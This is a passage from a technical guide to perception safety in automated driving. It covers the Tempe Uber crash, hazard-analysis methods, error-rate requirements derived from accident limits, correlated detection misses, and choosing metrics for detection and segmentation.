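| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
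| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software used an object's earlier positions to predict its path. Whenever the object's class changed, the software discarded those positions and based its prediction on what objects of the new class usually do. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and that an "other" object would stay where it was. For a woman walking steadily across the road, it therefore alternated between predicting that she would stay still and predicting that she would travel along the next lane. None of its predictions put her in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact.

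The car still had room to stop 3.9 seconds before impact. It was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact and travelling at 44.8 mph. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s², with deceleration increasing at 5 m/s³, so stopping from that speed would have taken about 42 metres.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms. After the delay, the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, and the design did not allow hard braking just to soften an impact. The system began to slow the car gradually and sounded an alert. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

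In the procedure's terms, the output was a class label and its consumer was the path prediction. The deviation was that the label changed from frame to frame, the behaviour was that the car kept its speed, and the situation was a person crossing at night away from a crosswalk. Molloy and McDermid use the crash to illustrate both "late" and "intermittent". They write that the system identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact, but the NTSB found that the system never did. The system was not designed to consider pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, which is an insufficiency of specification.

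An analysis limited to missed objects would have overlooked this failure. An analyst who considered only the detector's output might also have rated "vehicle in place of pedestrian" as minor, since the car has to avoid both. The danger arose because the label kept changing and the software discarded the object's history each time. Uber later changed the software to keep that history. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that its revised system would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own estimate of the combined effect of all its changes.

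The crash also shows how easily a controllability rating can be wrong. Uber relied on the operator to brake in an emergency, but the operator was streaming a television show and, before the crash, had spent 34% of the driving time on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console.

### Choosing a method

Applying guide words to the output helps connect an error to the car's behaviour but does little to explain why the error happens. Molloy and McDermid's tables repeatedly list "incorrect interpretation of camera data" as a cause, which is true but doesn't help anyone decide which images to collect or what to fix.

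For causes in the scene, a team can draw on *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015). It models computer vision as a flow of information from light sources, through air and off objects, to the camera and the algorithm, and applies 17 guide words to 52 parameters of this model. The 884 combinations led to 947 entries, such as a surface with no texture, or a reflection that the algorithm takes for a real scene. The work took nine experts a year.

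Few teams could justify repeating that effort, but filtering the published list takes much less work. Six experts did this for stereo vision, which estimates distance from two cameras, and judged 289 entries relevant. They found only 76 of these in KITTI, a well-known set of road images, so about three quarters of the relevant conditions had no example there. All six algorithms tested made errors more often in areas marked as showing the conditions than in the images as a whole, by factors of 1.05 to 2.23. The KITTI results are the least certain, because many marked areas lacked reliable true distances.

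Zendel and colleagues define a hazard as anything that causes a loss of information, and their model does not include a vehicle. Their checklist therefore supplies triggering conditions for step 5, but the analyst still has to connect each one to a consumer of the perception output and to a traffic situation. Zendel (2023), in *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, uses the checklist to plan test data and find gaps in it, which is the use that best justifies the effort.

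In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists how each part of a system can fail and traces the effects upwards. Torc's *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025) reports that Salay, Angus and Czarnecki applied the method to a classification model in 2019, with a driving case study. A classifier's natural failure modes are confusions between classes, and the analysis is quick to set up when the class list is short. But a table of class confusions does not cover a bounding box in the wrong place or two people merged into one. Torc, which develops self-driving lorries, applies FMEA to the steps of building a model. This helps to find weak points in data and training, but the analyst must still link the results to what the vehicle does.

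Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) combine both viewpoints in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. Their method, HILLS, applies guide words at three levels: the whole system, the development of the model, and the inside of the network. They tried it on an underwater vehicle that uses a YOLO detector to find its dock. At the system level, one hazard was an erratic path, and one possible cause was missing camera data. At the development level, wrong labels led to low accuracy, and the remedy was to check the labels. Inside the network, unsuitable settings could discard image detail. The guide words for the two lower levels include "perturbed", for data that an attacker has altered.

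HILLS suits a team that trains its own model and can act on what it finds at the lower levels, which are of little use to a team that buys a finished detector. The levels are hard to connect. Qi and colleagues suggest linking entries that share a guide word, but concede that experts may choose different words for the same cause. They also sketch a probability model of the links, using made-up numbers for illustration, and leave its practical use as an open question.

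*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) as a method in which analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then draw the system as a hierarchy of controllers, look for unsafe control actions, and write a constraint to prevent each one. A control action can be unsafe because it is missing, happens at all, comes at the wrong time, lasts too long, or ends too soon. The method is meant to find accidents in which every part works as designed.

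The Tempe crash is a good example of what STPA adds. "The planner withholds braking for one second after it recognises an emergency" is an unsafe control action. A HAZOP of the perception output would not find it, because by then the system had correctly placed Herzberg in the car's path. STPA is weaker on the output itself, where a single line such as "wrong feedback from perception" may cover everything from a missing box to a flickering label. For this reason, Molloy and McDermid prefer a model of information flow for sensing and keep STPA for the whole vehicle. They also found STPA limited where a driver and a system share control, although analysts can extend it.

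A first STPA takes moderate effort. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests a pilot with one or two people, and a few weeks' training for someone who already works in system safety. The estimate is for general AI systems, and a complete car would need more. Qi and colleagues consider HAZOP easier to carry out and explain than STPA, but they left STPA for future work, so their view is not based on trying both.

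For a single detector or segmentation network, the sensible starting point is a HAZOP of its output, with triggering conditions taken from the CV-HAZOP list and the team's own test failures. STPA is worth adding when the output feeds several controllers, or when functions such as emergency braking can override one another.

### Using language models

Much of this work consists of filling in tables, and engineers have begun to give it to language models. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases from real car projects, for which certified engineers had written the hazards and ratings. They held out 1,000 of these to test nine models. All the cases concern one malfunction, unintended drive force, in different traffic situations, and none concerns perception.

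The models were good at naming who was at risk, scoring up to 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Wu and colleagues describe their hazard texts as often plausible. But when a judging model compared the models' chain of events with the engineers' version, the best score was only 0.2, so a fluent description of an accident can leave out what makes the situation dangerous.

The models rated risk poorly, with a best ASIL score of 0.261 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare levels the same weight as common ones. They were particularly weak on controllability. Asking them to reason step by step raised the share of level A to C cases that they rated as QM, the most dangerous kind of error, from 14.9% to 41.0%. Newer models may do better, but a team should test that on its own past analyses before relying on them.

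Tetteh and colleagues list other failures of such tools, including citations of standards that don't exist and constraints too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". In their STPA tool, ordinary software creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or explain why the combination does not apply, so it cannot silently skip one. Their runs produced 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system, which an engineer still has to judge.

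The same arrangement would suit a perception HAZOP. Software can generate the grid of outputs and guide words, and a language model can suggest deviations and triggering conditions for the team to check against images. The evidence so far is against using the model to exclude rows from further review.

### Common mistakes

A common mistake is to list model errors without identifying the software that uses the output. An entry such as "The network confuses poles with people" could mean needless braking, a missed pedestrian or nothing at all, depending on which software uses the label. The row isn't ready for a risk rating until someone can name that software.

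Another mistake is to treat every error as hazardous. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) notes that other components may mask an error even in a critical situation. Salay and colleagues leave benign misperceptions out of the safety argument, even though too many of them can make a car drive badly. In one of Molloy and McDermid's examples, a detector misses several people at a crossing but finds the one most exposed to traffic, so the car still behaves safely. In another, a Tesla mistakes the moon for an amber traffic light. This may have no effect on an empty road, but if the car slows down, a driver behind may not expect it.

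Teams can also misread a QM rating as proof that a component is safe. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) calls this a persistent misunderstanding. The rating comes from an analysis of malfunctions and does not cover functional insufficiencies.

Finally, the people who wrote the table will find it hard to see what it lacks. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) recommend writing down "defeaters", specific reasons to doubt a claim, and answering each one. For the half-hidden pedestrian, a reviewer might object that nobody considered a child shorter than the van's bonnet, or that the team took its description of the tracker's behaviour after a change of class from the documentation without testing it. The team then has to add a row, run the test, or explain why the objection does not apply.

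## Deriving error-rate requirements from a hazard

A hazard table can show that a missing bounding box lets the car drive on towards a pedestrian, but it doesn't set a target error rate for the detector. No detector finds every object in every image, so the team has to work out how many misses the whole system can tolerate. In a safety case, the linking argument does this by connecting a limit on accidents to a limit on the component's errors. An engineer can work top-down, calculating from the accident limit what the component must achieve, or bottom-up, calculating from measured errors how many accidents they could cause. Aviation has a published example of the top-down method and road traffic has one of the bottom-up method, both detailed enough to recompute.

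### From missed signs to missed images

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives requirements for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. A neural network checks each camera image for the sign, and a simple rule then determines from several images whether to report one.

The hazard is a missing alert. The safety assessment rates this failure as minor because pilots also watch for signs, and aviation guidance allows minor failures a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree, which shows how component failures combine into a system failure, assigns 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the learnt component misses. This figure is halved, mainly because an average flight passes two such signs, to give 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one missed sign in 5,000.

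The faster the aircraft moves, the fewer images the system can use. At 15.4 m/s, an aircraft covers 46 metres during a pilot's three-second reaction and another 20 while braking at 6 m/s². If the network must detect the sign from 85 metres away, that leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, to capture images. Pai's system uses 12 images and reports a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them, so it fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more.

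Pai treats each image as an independent trial with the same miss probability p, like the toss of a biased coin. The number of misses M then follows a binomial distribution:

P(M ≥ 7) = Σ C(12, m) pᵐ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵐ, summed from m = 7 to 12

Here C(12, m) is the number of ways to spread m misses over 12 images. With p = 0.1, the terms are:

| Misses | Ways to arrange them | Probability |
|---|---|---|
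| 7 | 792 | 4.68 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 8 | 495 | 3.25 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 9 to 12 | 299 | 0.17 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | 1,586 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten would thus make the system miss one sign in 20,000, a quarter of the limit. At p = 0.124, the total reaches the limit of 2.0 × 10⁻⁴. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 in testing and sets 0.124 as the highest true rate the network may have.

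These numbers depend heavily on the reporting rule. By the same formula, requiring 7 hits lowers the highest tolerable miss rate to about 0.083, and requiring 5 raises it to about 0.17. (Pai reads 0.087 and 0.177 from a graph, but the formula gives both rates a failure probability slightly above the limit.) An earlier version of the design, based on a Poisson approximation, required 5 hits and allowed a miss rate of 0.19. The binomial formula gives that combination a failure probability of 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, twice the limit.

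If a single detection were enough to trigger an alert, the network could miss the sign in 49% of images and still meet the limit, but any false detection would also trigger an alert. Pai leaves false detections to future work and says the requirements are too optimistic without accounting for them. A team also needs a limit on false alerts before it can decide how many detections to require.

The next step is to decide how much test data can show that the network meets its requirement. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average over n independent samples is likely to be from the true value:

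n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The tolerance ε is 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124. The permitted chance δ of a larger deviation is 0.001. This gives 7.601 / 0.000288, or 26,393 samples after rounding up. The inequality holds for any distribution, which makes it pessimistic. A normal approximation would need about 6,800 samples, and Pai accepts such alternatives where their assumptions hold. Both figures are for independent samples. A team that films 2,200 approaches and takes 12 images from each has 26,400 images but far fewer independent samples, because the images from one approach show the same sign in the same light.

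Another of Pai's requirements limits misses to 18.7% of the 12 images, which is the expected number of misses plus one standard deviation. This allows at most two misses, but a network with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would have three or more in 11% of approaches, even if the images were independent. An assessor therefore has to ask whether the 18.7% limit applies to every approach or only on average.

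A miss rate of 0.1 also doesn't indicate what another system needs. *MTBF Model for AVs* calculates that severe perception misses on a highway must be rarer than 10⁻⁴ for an automated car to match human drivers on severe accidents. The two cases differ in the accident limit, the definition of a miss and the ability of later software to bridge gaps.

### From missed cars to a crash rate

Salay and colleagues call their linking argument the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). Its central idea is the hazardous misperception pattern, which has two parts. One is a driving scenario in which a particular wrong action would end in a crash. The other is the set of error sequences that would cause that action. For each pattern, the argument multiplies three upper bounds:

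crash probability ≤ crash rate × misperception rate × exposure

Exposure means the same as in the risk ratings, but here it is a probability. The misperception rate is how often the dangerous errors occur within the scenario, and the crash rate is how often a crash follows them. The engineer adds up the results for all patterns, plus a remainder for hazards that nobody listed. For the remainder, Salay and colleagues suggest using a US catalogue of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. This assumes that automated cars crash in the same situations as human drivers, which is doubtful for hazards such as a chain across a driveway.

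In the worked example, an automated car travelling at up to 40 km/h approaches a stopped car. It uses PointPillars, a detector that draws boxes around objects in laser-scanner (lidar) data ten times a second. In normal operation, the automated car brakes gently, at 2.01 m/s², and stops 4 metres behind the other vehicle. If the detector misses the stopped car for long enough, the automated car stops braking and may accelerate.

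Salay and colleagues used physics and simulation to find the shortest dangerous interruption, which begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car and lasts 0.48 seconds. A rough calculation confirms this. At that distance the automated car is moving at 7.9 m/s. If it accelerates at 3.02 m/s² for half a second, it reaches 9.4 m/s with 15.3 metres left. Emergency braking at 2.86 m/s² would take 15.6 metres, so the automated car would hit the stopped car.

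Half a second is 5 frames. But the tracker keeps an object in memory until the detector has missed it 9 times in a row, so a crash takes at least 5 + 9 = 14 misses. The longest approach lasts 55 frames. Salay and colleagues count every approach with 14 or more misses as dangerous, whether or not the misses are consecutive, and set the crash rate to 1. This is cautious because two separate groups of 9 misses would do no harm.

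They assume an exposure of one stopped car every 500 metres. They divide driving into states, one per frame, and at full speed the car moves 1.11 metres between frames. The probability that a given state ends an approach to a stopped car is therefore 1.11/500, or 0.0022.

The only quantity left to measure is the detector's error rate, which is the share of test frames that show the dangerous error, here a missed car directly ahead. The formula printed in the paper appears to be reversed, because it counts the frames that do *not* show the error, but the reported values of about 0.05 make sense only as miss rates. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, reuse the method and count the frames that show the error.

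Salay and colleagues split the test frames into ordinary scenes and crowded ones, which had more than 10 objects within 40 metres, because they expected more misses in crowds. They added a margin for sampling error to each measured rate and put the results into the binomial formula, this time for 14 or more misses in 55 frames.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
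| Measured miss rate | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Margin (99% confidence) | 0.015 | 0.065 |
| Miss rate used | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Chance of 14 or more misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on share of scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The contributions add up to a misperception rate of 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ per approach. Multiplying by the crash rate of 1 and the exposure of 0.0022 gives 2.20 × 10⁻⁷ per state.

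A state lasts only a tenth of a second, so that number is less reassuring than it looks. With one approach every 500 metres and one crash in every 10,000 approaches, the bound allows one crash per 5,000 kilometres from this pattern alone. Salay and colleagues use the case to demonstrate the method and do not claim that the detector is safe enough. Anyone who quotes the result should still convert it into a distance or a time first.

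### What 67 frames do to the result

Crowded scenes supply almost 90% of the misperception rate, even though the detector missed the car ahead slightly less often in them (3 frames out of 67). The bound is high because the small number of frames produces a wide margin, which the binomial formula magnifies. Raising the miss rate from 0.067 to 0.110 makes 14 misses about 180 times as likely.

More test data would lower the misperception rate more than a better detector would. If the team had tested 1,479 crowded frames and found the same miss rate of 0.045, the margin would have shrunk to 0.014 and the misperception rate would have fallen to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, a ninth of the published figure.

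The published margin is probably too narrow. Salay and colleagues use a normal approximation, which they consider adequate above 30 frames, but it works badly with only 3 misses. An exact binomial interval at the same confidence raises the upper limit for crowded scenes from 0.110 to about 0.154. This raises the chance of 14 or more misses to 0.036, and the final bound to about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ per state, or one crash per 320 kilometres. The same formula gives one crash per 850,000 kilometres with the measured rates and no margin. Both results come from the same 1,546 frames, so the calculation is of very little use yet for estimating how often this car would crash.

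### When misses come together

All these results assume that a miss in one frame doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a detector that overlooks a faded sign in one image will probably overlook it again a tenth of a second later. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) explains that whether a detector finds an object depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings, and adds a hidden "detectable" state to a tracker to represent them.

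A Markov chain with two states, "found" and "missed", is a simple model of such runs, in which each frame tends to repeat the one before. The table applies this model to Pai's 12 images. The average miss rate is 0.1 in every row, so counting missed images alone could not distinguish the rows. The independent case is Pai's, and the other figures are new calculations.

| How misses occur | Chance of failing to report the sign |
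|---|---|
| Independently | 0.00005 |
| In runs of 2 images on average | 0.011 |
| In runs of 5 images on average | 0.057 |
| All 12 images found or all 12 missed | 0.1 |
| In the worst possible arrangement | 0.17 |

The limit is 0.0002, and runs of only two images give about fifty times that. The last row describes a network that misses exactly 7 images in 17% of approaches and none in the rest, so none of its misses occur in an approach that has already failed.

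A few difficult signs are enough to cause the problem. Suppose that 1 sign in 100 is so dirty that the network never detects it, and that misses on the other signs are independent and bring the average miss rate to 0.1. The system then fails to report 1 sign in 100, which is fifty times the limit. To stay within the limit, no more than 1 sign in 5,000 can be undetectable, whatever the average miss rate.

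Pai acknowledges that images from one approach are not independent, and offers two replies. The first is that the requirements meet the safety limit by construction, and the binomial model serves only to set them. As the table shows, this holds only if misses are independent. The second reply, that verification must use realistic, correlated images, is sound. Pai's list also includes the original limit on missed signs, and a system that passes a test of that requirement is acceptable however its misses are distributed. The 0.1 miss rate is a useful design target, but meeting it does not show that the system meets the limit.

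In their case study, Salay and colleagues also assume that errors are independent from frame to frame. They note that this may hold for errors caused by rain, but not for those caused by a car's reflective surface, which will recur in every frame. They consider the assumption reasonable for typical cars and propose a separate formula for unusual ones. The correction could be large, because if the detector misses 1 in 1,000 stopped cars in every frame, those cars alone contribute 10⁻³ to the misperception rate, ten times the published total.

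Salvi and colleagues leave out the binomial step. They tested a camera detector, YOLOv5, on the same stopped-car scenario and treated each missed frame in the area ahead as a crash. Their miss rate of 0.23 and exposure of 0.0022 give 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per frame. This is in effect the all-or-nothing case, in which the detector either sees a car throughout the approach or never does. The vehicle would then hit nearly one stopped car in four, which no safety case could accept, so the argument has to account for the tracker's ability to bridge gaps in detection.

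Simulation can show which runs of misses are dangerous. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, used a two-state chain to hide objects from Apollo, an open-source driving system. When the car followed another vehicle towards a red light, raising the average detection rate reduced collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more. When a pedestrian was crossing the road, frequent brief losses of the track were dangerous, for much the same reason as in the Tempe crash. The error pattern therefore has to be worked out separately for each scenario, as ISCaP requires.

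Other fields have replaced the binomial distribution. *Finding a Landing Site on an Urban Area* (2022) uses a generalised version that allows for correlation between a drone's repeated observations of the same patch of ground. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) offers a conservative Bayesian method in which confidence depends on both the number of failures and how many occur in succession. Such models need an estimate of the correlation or a prior belief about it, and a team with few recorded failures will struggle to justify either.

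The most direct remedy is to count whole approaches instead of images. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, give the minimum number of independent units needed to show that an error rate is below a limit α, with a chance δ of being wrong:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

This minimum applies when the test finds no errors, and any error raises it. For Pai's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and δ = 0.05, the system would have to report the sign in about 15,000 approaches without a failure. The result would not depend on how misses cluster within an approach, but the approaches would have to be independent, so filming one sign 15,000 times would not be enough. For the stopped car, a misperception rate of 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ would require about 30,000 approaches, whereas the frame-based calculation used 1,546 frames.

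Public datasets are far too small to test such error limits. Patel and Jung find that testing even a limit of 1 in 100 takes 368 independent recordings, while the validation set of nuScenes, a large driving dataset, has 150. They ran 240 tests of whether a lidar detector still met its error limit after a change such as rain or greater distance. Of these, 168 were conclusive when they counted every frame as independent, but only 5 were when they counted recordings instead. Their limit covers false detections, and they call for a second one on missed objects, which would have the same counting problem.

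A team can reduce the burden by giving persistent causes their own entries. In ISCaP's terms, dirty signs or reflective cars become separate conditions with their own frequency and miss rate. The team can then deliberately collect recordings of those conditions. It still has to identify them, which is why the triggering conditions in the hazard analysis matter to the calculation.

### What to count when there are no boxes

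Pai's calculation and the stopped-car case both begin with a yes-or-no result for one object in one frame. Pai counts a hit when the detector produces a correct box with the correct class, while Salay and colleagues count a miss when no box in the frame matches the car ahead. Counting missed objects is natural in both cases because the hazard is a failure to warn or brake, and because a detector outputs separate objects that a tester can match to real ones.

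A semantic segmentation network outputs no objects to match. Its miss rate per pixel is easy to calculate but is a poor measure of the hazard. A distant pedestrian might occupy an area 50 pixels high and 20 wide in an image of two million pixels. A network that labels that whole area "road" can still label more than 99.9% of the image correctly. The same number of wrong pixels spread thinly along the kerb would produce the same score but probably do no harm.

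Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021), in *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, propose a yes-or-no result for each frame that takes account of where the errors are. It works in three steps:

1. Ignore errors outside the part of the image that matters for safety.
2. Ignore errors on the edge of an object if the wrong label belongs to the other side of that edge. This relies on the planner keeping enough distance from objects.
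3. Slide a square window over the image and call the frame unsafe if the share of wrong pixels in any window reaches a threshold.

The smallest object that matters determines the smallest window to test. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, one pixel covers 0.93 centimetres at a distance of 50 metres, so an object 30 centimetres wide would need a window about 32 pixels wide. Larger windows must be tested too, because some errors exceed the threshold only there. Cheng and colleagues show a pattern of errors that fills at most a quarter of any 2 × 2 window but four ninths of a 3 × 3 window, so only the 3 × 3 window exceeds a threshold of 0.4. They also show how to rule out very large windows. With 10,000 wrong pixels and a threshold of 0.5, no window of 142 × 142 pixels or more can reach that threshold.

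The stopped-car argument could use "unsafe" frames instead of missed objects, but the team would have to adapt the definition of "unsafe" to the hazard. Cheng and colleagues give all wrong labels equal weight, so labelling a van "lorry" makes a frame as unsafe as labelling it "road". For a failure to brake, only errors that label an obstacle as free space should count. Needless braking would need a separate count of errors that label free space as an obstacle.

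The edge rule causes a more serious problem for thin objects. Every pixel of a chain two pixels thick lies on an edge, so if the network labels the whole chain "road", the second step discards all the errors and the frame passes. A team whose vehicle may encounter chains or barrier arms has to either switch off the edge rule for those classes or test them separately.

The number of unsafe frames that leads to a crash has to be worked out again too. The stopped-car figure of 14 misses in a row includes nine during which a tracker retains the car's box. In a design that sends pixel labels to the planner without a tracker, five misses in a row could be enough to cause a crash.

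## Choosing metrics and test data that fit the task

A requirement that a network miss at most one object in ten can't be tested until someone defines a miss. For bounding boxes, the definition depends on how closely a box must fit the object. For pixel labels, it needs a rule that combines hundreds of thousands of right and wrong labels into one result. Benchmarks have standard definitions, but researchers designed them to rank models, and a score that ranks models well can still hide the error that matters for a hazard.

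Suppose a camera takes 752 × 480 pixel images with a horizontal field of view of 45 degrees. Its focal length is 376 / tan 22.5°, or about 908 pixels. A pedestrian 1.75 metres tall and 0.5 metres wide, standing 80 metres away, is then 908 × 1.75 / 80 ≈ 20 pixels tall and 908 × 0.5 / 80 ≈ 6 pixels wide. The pedestrian covers about 120 of the image's 360,960 pixels, or 0.03%.

### Scores for boxes

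Testers usually match predicted boxes to true ones by intersection over union (IoU). If the predicted box around the distant pedestrian is one pixel too far to the side, it shares 5 of the 7 pixel columns that the two boxes cover together, so the IoU is 0.71. An offset of two pixels, or 18 centimetres at that distance, gives 4 of 8, an IoU of 0.5. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, list 0.5 and 0.7 as the common thresholds, so the second box passes one test and fails the other. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) chooses 0.7 for a camera-based landing system because safety may require more accurate positions. For pedestrian braking, however, testers using that threshold would count a box 18 centimetres off as both a missed person and a false detection, although the car would probably brake correctly. The threshold should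 be based on the position error that the planner can tolerate.

Each box that matches an object is a true positive, each box without a match is a false positive, and each object without a matching box is a false negative. Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of objects found. If a test contains 10 pedestrians and the detector draws 9 boxes, 8 of them correct, precision is 8/9, or 0.89, and recall is 8/10, or 0.80. The F1 score combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), here 0.84.

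Failures to brake mainly reflect low recall, and needless braking mainly reflects low precision. High precision alone can be misleading. *See&Say* (2026), which maps hazards in places where delivery drones might drop a parcel, reports a precision of 0.997 for a competing method and warns that a method can score this high and still ignore obstacles.

Testers can't count true negatives in object detection, because an image contains countless places where the detector correctly drew no box. A false alarm rate therefore has no natural denominator, so testers count false boxes per image instead. They can also score each frame as a whole. Hawkins, for example, requires that in more than 99% of frames without a stop sign, the road-sign detector report none. At ten frames a second, that still allows a false stop sign about every ten seconds on average, so later software has to filter out false reports.

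Average precision (AP) summarises precision and recall over all confidence thresholds. Suppose a test contains four pedestrians and a detector outputs five boxes:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | No | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | No | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Each detected pedestrian adds 0.25 to recall, and average precision (AP) multiplies each 0.25 by the precision at that point: 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69. The fourth pedestrian was missed, so it adds nothing to the sum. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over classes, so an AP of 0.69 for pedestrians and 0.95 for cars gives an mAP of 0.82.

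A car runs its detector at a single confidence threshold, and AP does not measure performance at that threshold. This detector finds two of the four pedestrians at a threshold of 0.7 and three at 0.5. The last false box does not affect AP because it ranks below every correct box, but at a threshold of 0.2 the detector would still report it to the car as a pedestrian.

### Scores for pixels

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels labeled correctly. A network that labels every pixel of the distant pedestrian as "road" and makes no other mistake scores 99.97%. *Semantic Segmentation based Scene Understanding in Autonomous Vehicles* warns against comparing models by accuracy alone, because high accuracy does not always mean good segmentation.

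A pixel-level false alarm rate can look excellent despite a dangerous error because the number of true negatives is huge. For the class "person", every pixel of road, sky or building that the network does not label as a person is a true negative. If the network wrongly detects a pedestrian on an empty road, and the false detection covers 0.03% of the image, the false alarm rate is only 0.03%, even though the car may brake hard.

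The IoU of a class is the number of pixels correctly assigned to that class divided by the number that have the class in the labels, the prediction or both, so it excludes true negatives. Mean IoU (mIoU) is the average over all classes. With two classes, "person" and "everything else", the missed pedestrian gives an IoU of 0 for "person" and 0.9997 for "everything else", so the mIoU is 0.50.

But testers often add up the pixels of the whole test set before dividing. Suppose a second image shows a pedestrian at 8 metres, ten times as tall and ten times as wide, whom the network labels perfectly. The IoU for people is then 12,000/12,120, or 0.99, although the network missed one of the two pedestrians. *RAHF-Net* (2026) reports pedestrians and traffic signs separately because road and buildings dominate driving scenes. A safety test also needs to separate near people from distant ones.

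Boundary measures compare the outlines of regions and ignore their interiors. Suppose a network draws a road edge 200 pixels long, and 180 of those pixels lie within 2 pixels of the true edge. The true edge is 240 pixels long, and 192 of its pixels lie within 2 pixels of the drawn one. Boundary precision is then 180/200 = 0.90, recall is 192/240 = 0.80, and the F1 score is 0.85. A tolerance in pixels covers a greater distance when the edge is farther away. With the camera above, 2 pixels are 2 centimetres at 8 metres and 18 centimetres at 80 metres. The score averages along the edge, so a team worried about one bulge into the pavement should also measure the largest gap between the drawn and true edges.

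### Choosing by task

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) presents a systematic way to choose metrics for medical and biological image analysis. A large international group developed the framework through repeated rounds of expert consultation. The user first classifies the problem as image classification, object detection, semantic segmentation or instance segmentation, and then writes a "problem fingerprint". This records what matters about the target (its boundary, volume or centre, for example), how small it is, how unbalanced the classes are, and whether an output may contain no target. The user then follows a decision tree from the fingerprint to suitable metrics.

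Maier-Hein and colleagues say a common mistake is to score a detection problem as segmentation, which can hide that the model missed some objects. The pedestrian at 80 metres is such a case. They expect the framework to work outside medicine, and the table extends its reasoning to driving.

| What the planner needs | Task | Metrics that fit | Score that could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone is ahead | Detection | Recall at each range of distances, false boxes per image | mAP over all classes |
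| Whether anyone is ahead | Semantic segmentation | Share of people with enough correct pixels, false "person" patches per image | Pixel accuracy |
| Where the free road ends | Semantic segmentation | Edge error in metres, share of pavement labelled "road" | mIoU |
| How many people, and where each one is | Instance segmentation | Recall and precision of masks, number of merges and splits | IoU of the class "person" |

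The first two rows serve the same need but count different things, so comparing a detector's mAP of 0.80 with a segmentation network's mIoU of 0.80 doesn't show which one finds pedestrians better. *RAHF-Net* leaves 3D detectors out of its comparison because their outputs and labels differ. A fair comparison has to measure what the planner needs, such as the share of pedestrians that each design finds in time.

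### Safety metrics for segmentation

In 2021 Cheng and colleagues tried their metric, which classes each image as safe or unsafe, on street scenes from Cityscapes. They counted errors only in the bottom 70% of the image's height and the middle 60% of its width, and applied their edge rule. An image was classed as unsafe if at least half the pixels were wrong in any square window 20 or more pixels wide.

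Cheng and colleagues show two images in which the network labelled about 86% and 84% of the pixels correctly. The metric rated the first unsafe and the second safe. Pixel accuracy and the metric can therefore disagree, but two chosen images cannot show how often they do. Nobody tested whether a car would have behaved dangerously, so "unsafe" describes only the metric's rating.

With these settings, the metric would pass a network that missed the pedestrian at 80 metres. The pedestrian covers 120 pixels, and removing the edge pixels leaves 18 × 4, or 72. These make up at most 18% of the 400 pixels in a 20 × 20 window. Cheng and colleagues note that the window's shape can be changed to suit thin objects. In an upright window 5 pixels wide and 20 tall, 72% of the pixels would be wrong and the image would fail. *RailSafeNet* (2025), a tram safety system, may have a similar weakness, because its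 modified scores ignore small patches, with a patch size of 12 × 12 pixels. If that limit refers to area, which would be 144 pixels, it would exclude the same pedestrian.

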